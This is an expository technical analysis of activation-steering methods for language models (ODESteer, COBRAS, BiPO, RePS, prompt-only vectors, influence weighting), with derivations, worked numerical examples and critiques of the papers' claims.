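1. Run the labelled texts through the model and record each last-token activation at one layer. Zhao and colleagues used layer 15 in Falcon-7B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, where contrastive activation addition had worked best.
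2. Scale each activation to length 1 and compute its 8,000 features.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the features. Keep its weights as $w$, and add $\log(N_-/N_+)$ to its constant to get $b$.
4. For every new token, start from the activation and repeat ten times: compute the gradient of $\hat r$, scale it to length 1, and move the activation by $T/10$ along it.

The gradient in step 4 is, by the chain rule, $J_\phi(h)^\top w$, where $J_\phi$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the coordinates of $h$. Scaling it to length 1 prevents huge jumps where $\hat r$ is steep and makes $T$ the length of the path. Zhao and colleagues used $T$ values of 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B, presumably because activations in these models differ in size. They also tried fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a more accurate solver, but it improved TruthfulQA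 results by at most 0.6 percentage points, so they kept Euler's method.

If the scaling in step 2 counts as part of $\phi$, as it does in the description of ODESteer by Dalili and colleagues, then $\hat r$ depends only on the direction of $h$, and its gradient is always perpendicular to $h$. Each step then adds $(T/K)^2$ to the squared length of the activation, so $K$ steps add $T^2/K$. With $T = 5$, an activation of length 10 grows to 11.2 in a single step but only to 10.1 in ten steps, which turn it by at most about 28 degrees. Ten steps of ODESteer therefore come close to a rotation, even though each step is ordinary addition.

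The fitted function is probably not very curved in practice. For two activations of length 1 with cosine $c$ between them, the kernel equals $1 + 0.2c + 0.01c^2$, in which the linear term is much larger than the quadratic one. Scikit-learn, the library that Zhao and colleagues used, penalises large weights by default. With such a penalty, $\hat r$ is a weighted sum of these kernels, one for each training example, and an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $0.2 + 0.02c$, which ranges only from 0.18 to 0.22. Unless the examples' contributions nearly cancel, the direction should change slowly from one activation to the next, apart from the correction that keeps it perpendicular to $h$.

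A fitted $\hat r$ of 5 is also not reliable evidence that the activation is $e^5$ times as probable under one density as under the other. On TruthfulQA, Zhao and colleagues fitted 8,000 weights to about 2,400 examples, 40% of the question–answer pairs. With so many features, a flat boundary in feature space can usually separate the two sets perfectly. The likelihood alone would then drive the weights to infinity, so the penalty determines their size. Steering avoids this problem because it uses only the gradient's direction.

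### What the barrier function guarantees

In ODESteer, $\hat r$ serves as the barrier function, and the desired region is where it is zero or positive. Zhao and colleagues quote a simplified result: if $\nabla \hat r(h)^\top v(h) > 0$ for every $h$, then every path eventually enters the region and stays there. Moving along the normalised gradient appears to satisfy the condition, since the rate at which $\hat r$ rises is

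$$\frac{d\hat r}{dt} = \nabla \hat r^\top \frac{\nabla \hat r}{\lVert\nabla \hat r\rVert} = \lVert\nabla \hat r\rVert.$$

The "stays there" half holds because a value that never falls cannot drop back below zero. The stated condition does not guarantee the "eventually enters" half. For example, a function that starts at −2 and rises by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, never gets past −1. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues give a weaker version, with $\geq 0$ in place of $> 0$, and claim only that an activation inside the region stays inside. A method that left every activation unchanged would satisfy this weaker version.

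The paper's proof for ODESteer also falls short of the condition, which must hold everywhere, because it shows only that $\hat r$ rises "almost everywhere". The exceptions are points where the gradient is zero. They take up no volume, but gradient paths tend to end at them. In the one-coordinate example with variances 1 and 4, the gradient $-0.75h$ is zero only at $h = 0$, and every path leads there. The true log-ratio at that point is positive (about 0.69). A fitted surface could instead have a peak where its value is negative, and a path that climbed it would never reach the desired region.

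Steps of fixed length weaken the guarantee further, because they don't shrink near a peak and can overshoot it. In the same example, a step of 0.4 from $h = 0.1$ overshoots to −0.3 and lowers the log-ratio from 0.69 to 0.66.

ODESteer never uses the boundary of the region. The constant $b$ determines where $\hat r$ crosses zero, but it drops out of the gradient. ODESteer stops after a path of length $T$ whether or not the activation has reached the region, and it moves an activation that started inside it just as far.

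As a check, Zhao and colleagues plotted $\hat r$ along the paths of 100 activations from untruthful answers, and it rose consistently. This confirms that the solver increases $\hat r$ as intended, but not that $\hat r$ still matches the true ratio where the paths end, or that the model then answers truthfully. The "feedback control" that the paper counts among the method's advantages has the same limitation. Each step responds to the activation's new position, but the feedback comes from $\hat r$, since the model's later layers run only after all ten steps.

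### COBRAS puts the activations on a sphere

Dalili and colleagues make the rotation explicit. Like Spherical Steering, COBRAS changes only the activation's direction $u$, a point on the unit sphere, and restores the original length at the end. The justification is that length varies little, by 2.5% to 7.3% in the summary figures for each model. But the variation reaches 16.5% in the first three layers of Falcon-7B and 14.6% in a later layer of GPT-OSS-20B, so the approximation is better in some layers than in others.

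On a sphere, the angle between two points replaces the distance, and arcs replace straight lines. The algorithm needs two operations. The first finds the arrow $\overrightarrow{u\,y}$, which starts at $u$, points along the shortest arc to $y$ and has a length equal to the angle between them. The second walks from $u$ along an arrow's direction $v$ for an arc of length $\Delta$:

$$u' = \cos(\Delta)\,u + \sin(\Delta)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

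### The Schrödinger bridge

In the early 1930s, Erwin Schrödinger asked how a cloud of diffusing particles most probably moved between its starting distribution and a later observed one that diffusion would hardly ever produce. The answer, now known as a Schrödinger bridge, is the random motion that has the required start and end distributions and otherwise differs as little as possible from plain diffusion.

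For COBRAS, the start is the distribution $p_-$ of undesired activations and the end is the distribution $p_+$ of desired ones. Plain diffusion is Brownian motion on the sphere, which has no preferred direction. Writing $Q$ for its distribution over whole paths and $P$ for that of the steered motion, the problem is

$$\min_P\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_0 = p_-,\ P_1 = p_+.$$

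The KL divergence is again an average log-likelihood ratio, this time for paths. The solution multiplies each path's probability under $Q$ by two factors called Schrödinger potentials, $f$ for its starting point and $g$ for its end point. Both potentials extend to times in between. For a particle at $u$ at time $t$, $g(u,t)$ is the average of $g$ over the end points that plain diffusion would take it to, and $f(u,t)$ is the corresponding average of $f$ over the points where the particle could have started. The density of particles at time $t$ is proportional to $f(u,t)\,g(u,t)$.

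The bridge is random, but a deterministic flow reproduces its distribution at every moment:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla \log\frac{g(u,t)}{f(u,t)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the speed of the diffusion and the gradient is the one along the sphere. A gradient of a log-ratio thus comes out of a transport problem instead of being an assumption, which is the derivation that Dalili and colleagues found missing from earlier work. It is a ratio of potentials, though, and not yet the ratio of densities.

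### Sinkhorn fitting

Estimating the potentials from examples only requires knowing which desired activations each undesired one moves to. The KL divergence splits into a term for the pair of endpoints and a term for the path between them, and the path term is zero if the path is plain diffusion. This leaves a table with a row for each undesired example $u_j^-$ and a column for each desired example $u_i^+$. The entry $P_{ji}$ is the share of the total mass that moves from $u_j^-$ to $u_i^+$. Each row must sum to $1/N_-$ and each column to $1/N_+$.

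The fit starts from reference weights that approximate diffusion by favouring nearby pairs:

$$Q_{ji} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\text{angle}(u_j^-,u_i^+)^2}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

A small $\varepsilon$ makes pairs of distant points rare, and a large one makes all pairs about equally likely. Sinkhorn's algorithm then rescales each row of $Q$ to the required sum, followed by each column. Rescaling the columns changes the row sums slightly, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the row and column sums are correct. The potentials $f_j$ and $g_i$ are the accumulated row and column multipliers, so $P_{ji} = f_j\,g_i\,Q_{ji}$.

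Dalili and colleagues start all potentials at 1, run five rounds, and store logarithms so that tiny numbers don't round to zero. They set $\varepsilon$ to the square of the median angle between an example and its fifth-nearest neighbour.

### The steering field: attraction minus repulsion

The table says where the examples go, but the model produces new activations. For these, COBRAS computes

$$v(u) = \sum_i w_i^+\,\overrightarrow{u\,u_i^+} \;-\; \sum_j w_j^-\,\overrightarrow{u\,u_j^-},$$

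an average of the arrows to the desired examples minus an average of the arrows to the undesired ones. The weights in each average add up to 1. For a desired example,

$$w_i^+ \propto k(u,u_i^+)\sum_j f_j\,Q_{ji}\,k(u,u_j^-), \qquad k(u,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{angle}(u,y)^2}{2\beta}\right).$$

The kernel $k$ measures closeness, and its bandwidth $\beta$ determines how quickly its value falls with distance. A desired example therefore gets a large weight if it is near $u$ and the reference weights link it to undesired examples near $u$. The weights $w_j^-$ follow from the same formula with the two sets exchanged and $g_i$ in place of $f_j$.

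This field differs from the bridge's velocity because it does not change with $t$. It is also not quite the gradient of any log-ratio of kernel sums, because Dalili and colleagues hold the sums over the opposite set fixed while they differentiate. This omits two terms, which they write out. The activations that COBRAS moves are therefore not guaranteed to end up distributed like the desired ones, although they would under the exact flow.

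### A case with four points

A small patch of a sphere is nearly flat, so this example uses a plane. Suppose the undesired points are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and the desired points are $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$. The nearest desired point is one unit above the first undesired point and one unit to the right of the second. The mean difference is $(0.5, 0.5)$, a diagonal, which is the wrong direction for both undesired points.

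With $\varepsilon = 1$, the reference weights are proportional to $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ for the two near pairs (squared distance 1) and $e^{-2.5} = 0.082$ for the two far pairs (squared distance 5). Each row and column must sum to 0.5, which gives 0.440 for a near pair and 0.060 for a far pair, so 88% of each undesired point's mass goes to its neighbour. Because the layout is symmetric, all four potentials are equal once the reference weights sum to 1, and they cancel from the weights.

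Now steer an activation that sits at $(0,1)$, with $\beta = 1$. Its closeness to the undesired points is 1 and 0.368, and to the desired points 0.607 and 0.082. The unscaled weights of the desired points are

$$\begin{aligned}
(0,2):&\quad 0.607 \times (0.440\times 1 + 0.060\times 0.368) = 0.280\\
(2,0):&\quad 0.082 \times (0.060\times 1 + 0.440\times 0.368) = 0.018
\end{aligned}$$

or 0.94 and 0.06 after scaling. The same calculation for the undesired points gives 0.91 and 0.09. On a plane, the arrow from $u$ to $y$ is $y - u$, and because both sets of weights add up to 1, $u$ cancels. What is left is a mean difference with local weights:

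$$v = 0.94\,(0,2) + 0.06\,(2,0) - 0.91\,(0,1) - 0.09\,(1,0) \approx (0.03,\ 0.97).$$

The activation moves almost straight up. By symmetry, an activation at $(1,0)$ would move almost straight to the right, so a single steering vector could not produce both moves.

If the activation has already reached the desired point $(0,2)$, the same formulas give $v \approx (-0.01, 1.01)$, which would move it further upward and away from all the examples, because the field doesn't specify where to stop.

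### The limit of large $\varepsilon$, and the settings in use

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the reference weights become equal. The sum over undesired examples is then the same for every desired example and cancels, which leaves $w_i^+ = k(u,u_i^+)/\sum_{i'}k(u,u_{i'}^+)$. With these weights, the field is exactly

$$v(u) = \beta\,\nabla\log\frac{\hat p_+(u)}{\hat p_-(u)}, \qquad \hat p_\pm(u) = \frac{1}{N_\pm}\sum_i k(u,u_i^\pm).$$

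Each $\hat p$ is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every example and averages the bumps. The normalizing constant is omitted because it cancels in the ratio. Using these estimates gives the log-density-ratio gradient without assuming that the clouds are Gaussian or have any other particular shape. Dalili and colleagues prove that the COBRAS field approaches this gradient at a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ when the examples and $\beta$ stay fixed. They do not prove that the estimated gradient approaches the gradient of the true ratio as the number of examples grows.

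The version they run is some way from this limit. Its $\varepsilon$ is small, and at every step it sets a new bandwidth for each set, equal to the squared angle from $u$ to the farthest example in that set. This bandwidth is so wide that $k$ always lies between $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ and 1, so even the farthest example counts for at least 61% of what an example at $u$ would.

| Weights used at $(0,1)$ | Angle between $v$ and straight up |
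|---|---|
| Equal weights (mean difference) | 45° |
| Bandwidth 1, large $\varepsilon$ | 2°, to the left |
| Bandwidth 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2° |
| Farthest-example bandwidth, large $\varepsilon$ | 36° |
| Farthest-example bandwidth, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 25° |

The bridge adds almost nothing with a narrow kernel, because closeness alone is enough to identify the right neighbour. It improves the direction with the wide kernel that COBRAS uses, but the result is still more than halfway to the plain mean difference. In thousands of dimensions, the distances from one activation to the examples usually differ much less than in this toy case, so the kernel weights are even more equal.

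In one of the paper's own experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B, giving all examples equal weight lowered the TruthfulQA score by only 0.7 percentage points, less than one standard deviation across random seeds. With equal weights and moderate angles, $v$ is roughly the mean difference with its component along $u$ removed, which is the direction Spherical Steering uses. COBRAS may therefore differ from Spherical Steering largely in its rule for how far to move.

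### The alignment coefficient

COBRAS scales $v$ to length 1 and sets the length of each of its $K$ steps separately:

$$\Delta = \frac{T}{K}\; s\; G\; \theta_0.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the angle before steering between the activation and $\mu$, the normalised mean difference. $T$ is an overall strength, set to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-7B in the tests with the support gate. The alignment coefficient $s$ and the support gate $G$ both lie between 0 and 1 and can only weaken the intervention.

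The alignment coefficient is

$$s(u) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(2\kappa\cos(u,\mu))}.$$

For the two opposite poles in Spherical Steering, at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the log-likelihood ratio is $2\kappa\cos(u,\mu)$. If the desired and undesired sets are equally common beforehand, Bayes' rule gives $s$ as the posterior probability that $u$ is undesired. Spherical Steering's own gate is the same quantity rescaled, since $-\tanh(\kappa\mu^\top u) = 2s - 1$.

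With the default $\kappa = 20$, the coefficient acts almost like a switch. As an activation's angle to $\mu$ increases from 85 to 95 degrees, $s$ rises from 0.03 to 0.97, and the arc through which COBRAS moves the activation grows from 1.6 to 60 degrees (with $T = 0.65$ and no gate). Many activations may lie in this narrow band, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The probability also depends on the two poles, which fit the data poorly. COBRAS computes $s$ once per token and keeps it fixed through all $K$ steps, so an activation that crosses to the desired side halfway through doesn't slow down.

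### The support gate

A prompt unlike any of the examples can still lie on the undesired side of $\mu$ and get a large $s$, which is why COBRAS also needs the support gate. The gate uses the potentials as weights in two kernel sums and multiplies the sums, in imitation of the bridge's density $f\,g$:

$$S(u) = -\log\left[\sum_j f_j\,k_g(u,u_j^-)\;\sum_i g_i\,k_g(u,u_i^+)\right].$$

A high $S$ means little support. The kernel $k_g$ has a very narrow bandwidth, $\beta_g = \varepsilon/256$. Dalili and colleagues show that as $\beta_g$ shrinks to zero, $2\beta_g S(u)$ approaches the squared distance to the nearest undesired example plus the squared distance to the nearest desired one. In the four-point case, this sum is 1 at $(0,1)$ and 345 at $(10,10)$, while the mean difference would push both points equally.

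To decide what counts as high, COBRAS computes $S$ for a reference set of prompts from the task on which it was fitted. If a fraction $q$ of them score lower than the new prompt, the gate is

$$G = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1-q}{1-p}\right\}.$$

For $p = 0.7$, steering has full strength up to the 70th percentile of the reference set, half strength at the 85th, and is off for a prompt that scores above the whole set. The gate also weakens steering for 30% of ordinary prompts from the right task, and its average value across all ordinary prompts from that task is about 85%.

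With these settings on Llama 3.1 8B, the gate averaged 50% on Natural Questions and 31% on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. It averaged 7% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and zero on the MMLU exam questions. Dalili and colleagues caution that this partly reflects format, because the mathematics and exam prompts contained several solved examples, while the factual questions used the same instruction as TruthfulQA. The gate may therefore be responding to unfamiliar prompt layout as much as to subject matter.

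COBRAS computes the gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and reuses it for the whole reply, so the gate stays the same even if the reply drifts to another subject. The main tests on the tasks that the steering was fitted to did not use the gate.

A simpler gate works with any steering method. It measures the angle $\rho$ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd-nearest undesired example, compares it with a reference angle $\rho_{\text{ref}}$, and multiplies the method's displacement by $1/(1+(\rho/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{200})$. The exponent makes this gate also act almost like a switch, with only 12% of the displacement left at 1% beyond the reference angle. The reference angle is the 98th percentile among the undesired examples, which are questions with answers attached, whereas the gate is applied to prompts without answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median TruthfulQA prompt fell at the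 96th percentile of the undesired examples' angles and the median GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, so a threshold at the 98th separates the two medians only narrowly.

### What the derivation of COBRAS leaves open

Dalili and colleagues state that their link to the log-density ratio assumes one fixed bandwidth for both sets and transport costs that vanish, which happens when $\varepsilon$ is large. Their working method meets neither condition, and they do not prove that its adaptive rule is optimal. They also note that the spherical geometry may not suit every architecture or layer.

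The other limit is memory and computation, which both grow with the product of the sizes of the two sets. With 100,000 examples in each, the table of distances alone takes 37 GiB, and fitting runs out of memory on an 80 GB GPU. During generation, the weights also have to be recomputed from the pairs at each of the ten steps for every token. In the timing test on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,311 desired and 1,672 undesired examples, each step went through 2.2 million pairs. ODESteer avoids this because after fitting it needs only the 8,000 weights and the random bucket assignments, however many examples it was fitted on.

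## How is a steering vector trained on the likelihoods of output texts?

ODESteer and COBRAS compute their steering changes from the activations at one layer. A steering vector can instead be trained to raise the likelihood ratio between desired and undesired output texts. Training runs both kinds of text through the whole network and adjusts the vector to make the desired ones more likely relative to the undesired ones. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing how a network's output depends on each adjustable number, carries the gradient from the output back to the layer where the vector is added and stops there. In a model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, training adjusts only the vector's 4,096 numbers while the model's billions of weights stay fixed.

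### The BiPO loss

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) as an alternative to mean-difference vectors. Contrastive activation addition computes such vectors from activations at the answer letter of a multiple-choice question. When Cao and colleagues appended the letter of a wealth-seeking answer and added the mean-difference vector, Llama 2 still recommended integrity and honesty. The activation at that letter evidently predicted poorly what the model would write next. BiPO instead trains the vector on whole answers, with a loss adapted from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for fine-tuning a model's weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

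Each training example has a prompt $x$, an answer $y_+$ that shows the target behaviour and an answer $y_-$ that shows the opposite. With $p_v$ for the model that has $v$ added to every token's activation at the chosen layer, and $p_0$ for the unsteered model, the loss is

$$L(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{p_{dv}(y_+\mid x)}{p_0(y_+\mid x)} - d\beta\log\frac{p_{dv}(y_-\mid x)}{p_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

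Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the examples and over a random sign $d$. The loss contains four likelihoods:

- $p_{dv}(y_+\mid x)$, the steered model's likelihood for the desired answer
- $p_{dv}(y_-\mid x)$, the steered model's likelihood for the undesired answer
- $p_0(y_+\mid x)$, the unsteered model's likelihood for the desired answer
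- $p_0(y_-\mid x)$, the unsteered model's likelihood for the undesired answer

The unsteered likelihoods are constant during training and come from running the same model without the vector, whereas DPO needs a separate reference model. The parameter $\beta$, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how large a change in likelihood is enough.

For each batch of examples, $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. When $d$ is $-1$, training subtracts the vector instead of adding it and flips the preference, so the loss falls when the undesired answer becomes more likely. This "bi-directional" training favours a vector whose negative produces the opposite behaviour.

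### Training starts by climbing the ratio over texts

Write the log-likelihood gap as $g(v) = \log p_v(y_+\mid x) - \log p_v(y_-\mid x)$. The loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(d\beta[g(dv)-g(0)])$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The chain rule adds a factor of $d\beta$ from outside the bracket and another $d$ from inside $g(dv)$, and since $d^2 = 1$ the signs cancel:

$$\nabla_v\,\ell = -\beta\;\sigma\big(-d\beta[g(dv)-g(0)]\big)\;\nabla g(dv),$$

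where $\nabla g(dv)$ is the gradient of $g$ at the point $dv$. At $v = 0$ the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, so averaging over the pairs gives

$$\nabla L(0) = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla g(0)\right].$$

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so the first step increases the average log-likelihood gap as steeply as possible. The random sign makes no difference at this point. Cao and colleagues start from $v = 0$, so this result applies to their algorithm, but they use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each coordinate by the size of its recent gradients. The first update therefore changes all coordinates by about the same amount and keeps little more of the gradient than the signs of its coordinates. A small update of this kind still widens the gap on the examples it was computed from, but not in the steepest direction.

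Because the same $v$ is added at every token, $\nabla g(0)$ is a sum over tokens. Each term measures how the gap would change if only that token's activation moved. The gradient has no component along a direction that doesn't affect the later layers' output, however well that direction separates the two sets of activations.

### One pair, worked through

For example, steering might raise the desired text's log-likelihood from −42 to −38 and lower the undesired text's from −40 to −45. The changes are $+4$ and $-5$, so the margin is 9. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = +1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.9) \approx 0.34$, down from $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ before steering. The desired text goes from about one seventh as likely as the undesired text to about 1,100 times as likely.

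This pair continues to change the vector because the factor $\sigma(-0.9) \approx 0.29$ in the gradient is still more than half its initial value of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the factor would be about 0.0001, and the pair would have almost no further influence.

The sign matters once $v$ has moved away from zero. Suppose subtracting the same vector widens the gap by 3 when it should narrow the gap. The loss for $d = -1$ is then $-\log\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.85$, and the average over both signs is 0.60, not much better than without steering. A vector that changed the gap by $+9$ when added and $-9$ when subtracted would average 0.34. Cao and colleagues compared different layers and lengths of training but didn't test a version without the random sign, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the random sign contributes.

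### RePS removes the reference likelihoods

Some concepts call for answers that the model would almost never write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a programming question. Wu, Yu and colleagues (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025) suspect that BiPO fails in these cases because the comparison with the unsteered model keeps the steered model too close to it. The gradient formula suggests how this could happen. If the answer that mentions the bridge starts with a log-likelihood 70 below the plain answer's, and steering closes 40 of that gap, the factor has already shrunk to $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$. The pair then contributes little to the gradient, although the plain answer is still $e^{30}$ times as likely.

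Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the steered likelihoods directly and divides each by the number of tokens $|y|$ in the text. Here $y_+$ is an answer that contains the concept and $y_-$ an ordinary answer to the same prompt:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y_+|}\log p_{\text{steer}}(y_+\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log p_{\text{steer}}(y_-\mid x),$$

$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y_-|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y_-\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y_+\mid x).$$

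The loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$. In $p_{\text{steer}}$ the model has the vector added at a positive strength. In $p_{\text{null}}$ it has the direction removed:

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\ h^\top v)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

For $v = (2,0)$, this turns the activation $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$ and leaves $(-3,4)$ unchanged. RePS thus trains one vector to bring out the concept when added and suppress it when projected out. However, Wu and colleagues tested suppression by adding the vector with a negative strength, so they did not directly test the projection used in training.

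The weighting terms are

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p_0(y_-\mid x) - \log p_0(y_+\mid x),\ 1\big),$$

$$\beta^- = \max\big(\log p_0(y_+\mid x) - \log p_0(y_-\mid x),\ 1\big).$$

They give the concept text more weight the less likely it is under the unsteered model. Computing them still requires $p_0$, so the method is not entirely reference-free.

The weights can be very large. Suppose both texts have 100 tokens, with unsteered log-likelihoods of −150 for the concept text and −80 for the plain one. Then $\beta^+ = 70$, $\beta^- = 1$ and, before the vector has any effect, $\Delta^+ = 70\times(-1.5) + 0.8 = -104.2$. When $\Delta^+$ is this negative, $\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$ is practically equal to $\Delta^+$, so the loss is nearly linear in $\Delta^+$. Minimising it mainly makes the concept text more likely, because the plain text counts one seventieth as much per token. For improbable concepts,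 RePS as written should therefore behave much like ordinary language-model training on the concept texts alone. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found that it usually beat that simpler objective on AxBench, a benchmark of steering toward hundreds of concepts, and they list the reason as an open question.

Part of RePS's lead over BiPO may also come from the steering strengths used in training. Wu and colleagues drew a new strength for each RePS training step, from 2 to 20 in the smaller Gemma 2 models and from 20 to 200 in the larger Gemma 3 models, so that the steering vector would be about as long as the activations it was added to. This made training much less erratic. They trained BiPO at a fixed strength of 1. Training needs only 72 pairs per concept, with answers written by GPT-4o mini, and takes five to eight minutes.

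### Unnormalised sums favour long answers

BiPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, so a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in preference. Suppose a vector raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, whatever the text is about. A desired answer of 100 tokens gains 5 and an undesired answer of 20 tokens gains 1, so the margin is 4 solely because of the difference in length. Dividing each sum by the answer's length makes both gains 0.05 and the margin zero.

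Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026, *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*) faced this problem when teaching Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the styles of 21 human mathematics tutors. They first fine-tuned the model on all the tutors' dialogues, so that it wrote like an average tutor. Each training pair then consisted of what a particular tutor wrote, as the desired text, and what the fine-tuned model wrote at the same point, as the undesired text. Their loss is BiPO's without the random sign and with $\beta = 1$. All tutors share one vector $v$. To imitate tutor $i$, they add $\delta_i v$ to the model's activations, where $\delta_i$ is a positive strength learned along with $v$. The strengths average 1. Training starts from a random vector, so the result for $v = 0$ does not apply.

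At full strength, the steered model wrote longer replies. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the unnormalised sums in the loss, which give long tutor replies larger margins than short ones and so train the vector to continue text that should stop. They kept the loss and reduced the vector's strength during generation instead. At half strength, the replies overlapped slightly more with the tutors' actual wording than unsteered replies did, but at full strength they overlapped less. A judge model's preference for the steered replies still rose with strength, from 53.6% to 58.2%. Some of that rise could be due to length. Wu and colleagues found that omitting the end-of-answer marker during training also led to high scores, and suspected that judge models prefer longer answers.

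The choice of layer may have made the problem worse. Lee and colleagues added the vector after the last of the model's 32 layers, when only a rescaling and the conversion to token scores remain. A vector added there shifts each token's score by a similar amount in every context, so if it lowers the end marker's score, it does so everywhere.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to each tutor. The desired text is always written by a human and the undesired text by the model, so the vector can lower the loss by making replies sound more human in general. Before the learned strengths are scaled to an average of 1, their logarithms have a standard deviation of only 0.106, so most tutors get nearly the same intervention. Lee and colleagues do find that the strengths order tutors from warm and step-by-step to terse. But comparing steered with unsteered replies can't separate this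 variation between tutors from a shift shared by all of them, and no human rated the results.

### Training vectors for the prompt only

BiPO and RePS vectors act on every token, including those the model generates. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens and no generated ones. A vector trained for the whole sequence does not transfer to this setting, because the best directions for the two cases differ.

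They also learn the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$, where Wu and colleagues search for the best strength of each vector after training. Joint training is delicate because the model only sees the product $\alpha v$, and one factor can grow while the other stands still. One update changes the product by

$$(\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v).$$

Bao and colleagues want none of these parts to vanish or explode as the number of activation coordinates $n$ grows. With the Adam optimizer, whose updates are about as large as the learning rate, this requires the two learning rates to be inversely proportional. Neither factor should start larger than the scale of its own learning rate. They start the entries of $v$ at about $1/\sqrt n$ and the strength $\alpha$ at a multiple of $\sqrt n$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the entries start at about 1/64 and the strength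 at a multiple of 64. The theory does not determine the multiples, so they have to be found by a grid search once for each layer of a model.

The vectors work with two objectives, plain language-model training on texts that contain the concept and a length-normalised comparison of the kind RePS uses. The comparison gave better steering, but the choice of where the vector acts made a larger difference, as these scores for Qwen2.5-32B on ten concepts show. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the overall score combines presence of the concept with fluency and instruction following.

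| Tokens that the vector changes | Best concept score | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens of prompt and answer | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| All tokens of the prompt | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First two and last two tokens of the prompt | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Each figure is the best result from a grid of settings, which biases all three rows upward. On a separate test with 100 concepts, the four-token vectors again scored higher, at 1.10 against 0.98.

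Vectors that act on only four tokens preserve much more of the model's ability than vectors that act on every token. On a shortened version of the GSM8K school mathematics test, the Qwen model solved 97% of the problems unsteered, 79% with a four-token vector, and 7% with a vector acting on every token. Some of the loss seems to come from having to work an unrelated concept into a solution, because asking for the concept in the prompt also lowered the score by a few points. On mathematics prompts of about a thousand tokens, the four-token vectors steered the two smaller Gemma models less well than the ordinary vectors did. Prompts that told the model to avoid the concept also suppressed the effect of four-token vectors more easily than that of ordinary vectors at full strength.

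### Using the likelihood gap to choose examples

A log-likelihood gap can also help without training a vector. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) observe in *Steering by Influence* that a mean over desired activations gives weak and strong examples of a concept equal weight, so they use the gap to find the strong ones.

They write short prompts with two completions each. For the concept of a giraffe, the prompt "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" has the completions "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". The gap for each prompt is

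$$\phi(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log p(y_+\mid x;\theta) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log p(y_-\mid x;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. They compute the gradient of $\phi$ with respect to those weights, scale it to length 1 and average over the prompts to get $q$. Example $m$ in the desired set then gets the influence score

$$-\,q^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_m,$$

in which $L_m$ is the model's negative log-likelihood for the example. The score estimates how much the gap would widen if the model trained a little more on that example. The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change of weights. Its inverse, made stable by adding $\lambda I$, discounts changes that would disturb the model broadly, much as the inverse covariance discounts noisy coordinates in the discriminant direction.

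Dixon and colleagues' method involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They standardise the scores within each layer and turn them into shares with a softmax. At a temperature of 1, an example one standard deviation above the average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one. At a very high temperature, all examples count about equally. The shares are used to fit a map that stretches and shifts each coordinate of the activation, so that undesired examples land where the desired examples with the largest shares are. The ratio over texts determines only how much each example counts, and the map is otherwise computed from the activations. They report better results than earlier maps of this type on toxicity, truthfulness and the introduction of chosen objects.

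### The first BiPO experiments

Cao and colleagues tested their method in 2024 on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small and old by present standards. They trained on 307 to 700 pairs for each persona or for hallucination, using a single A100 GPU. On Llama 2 they used layer 15, which earlier work on mean differences had found best.

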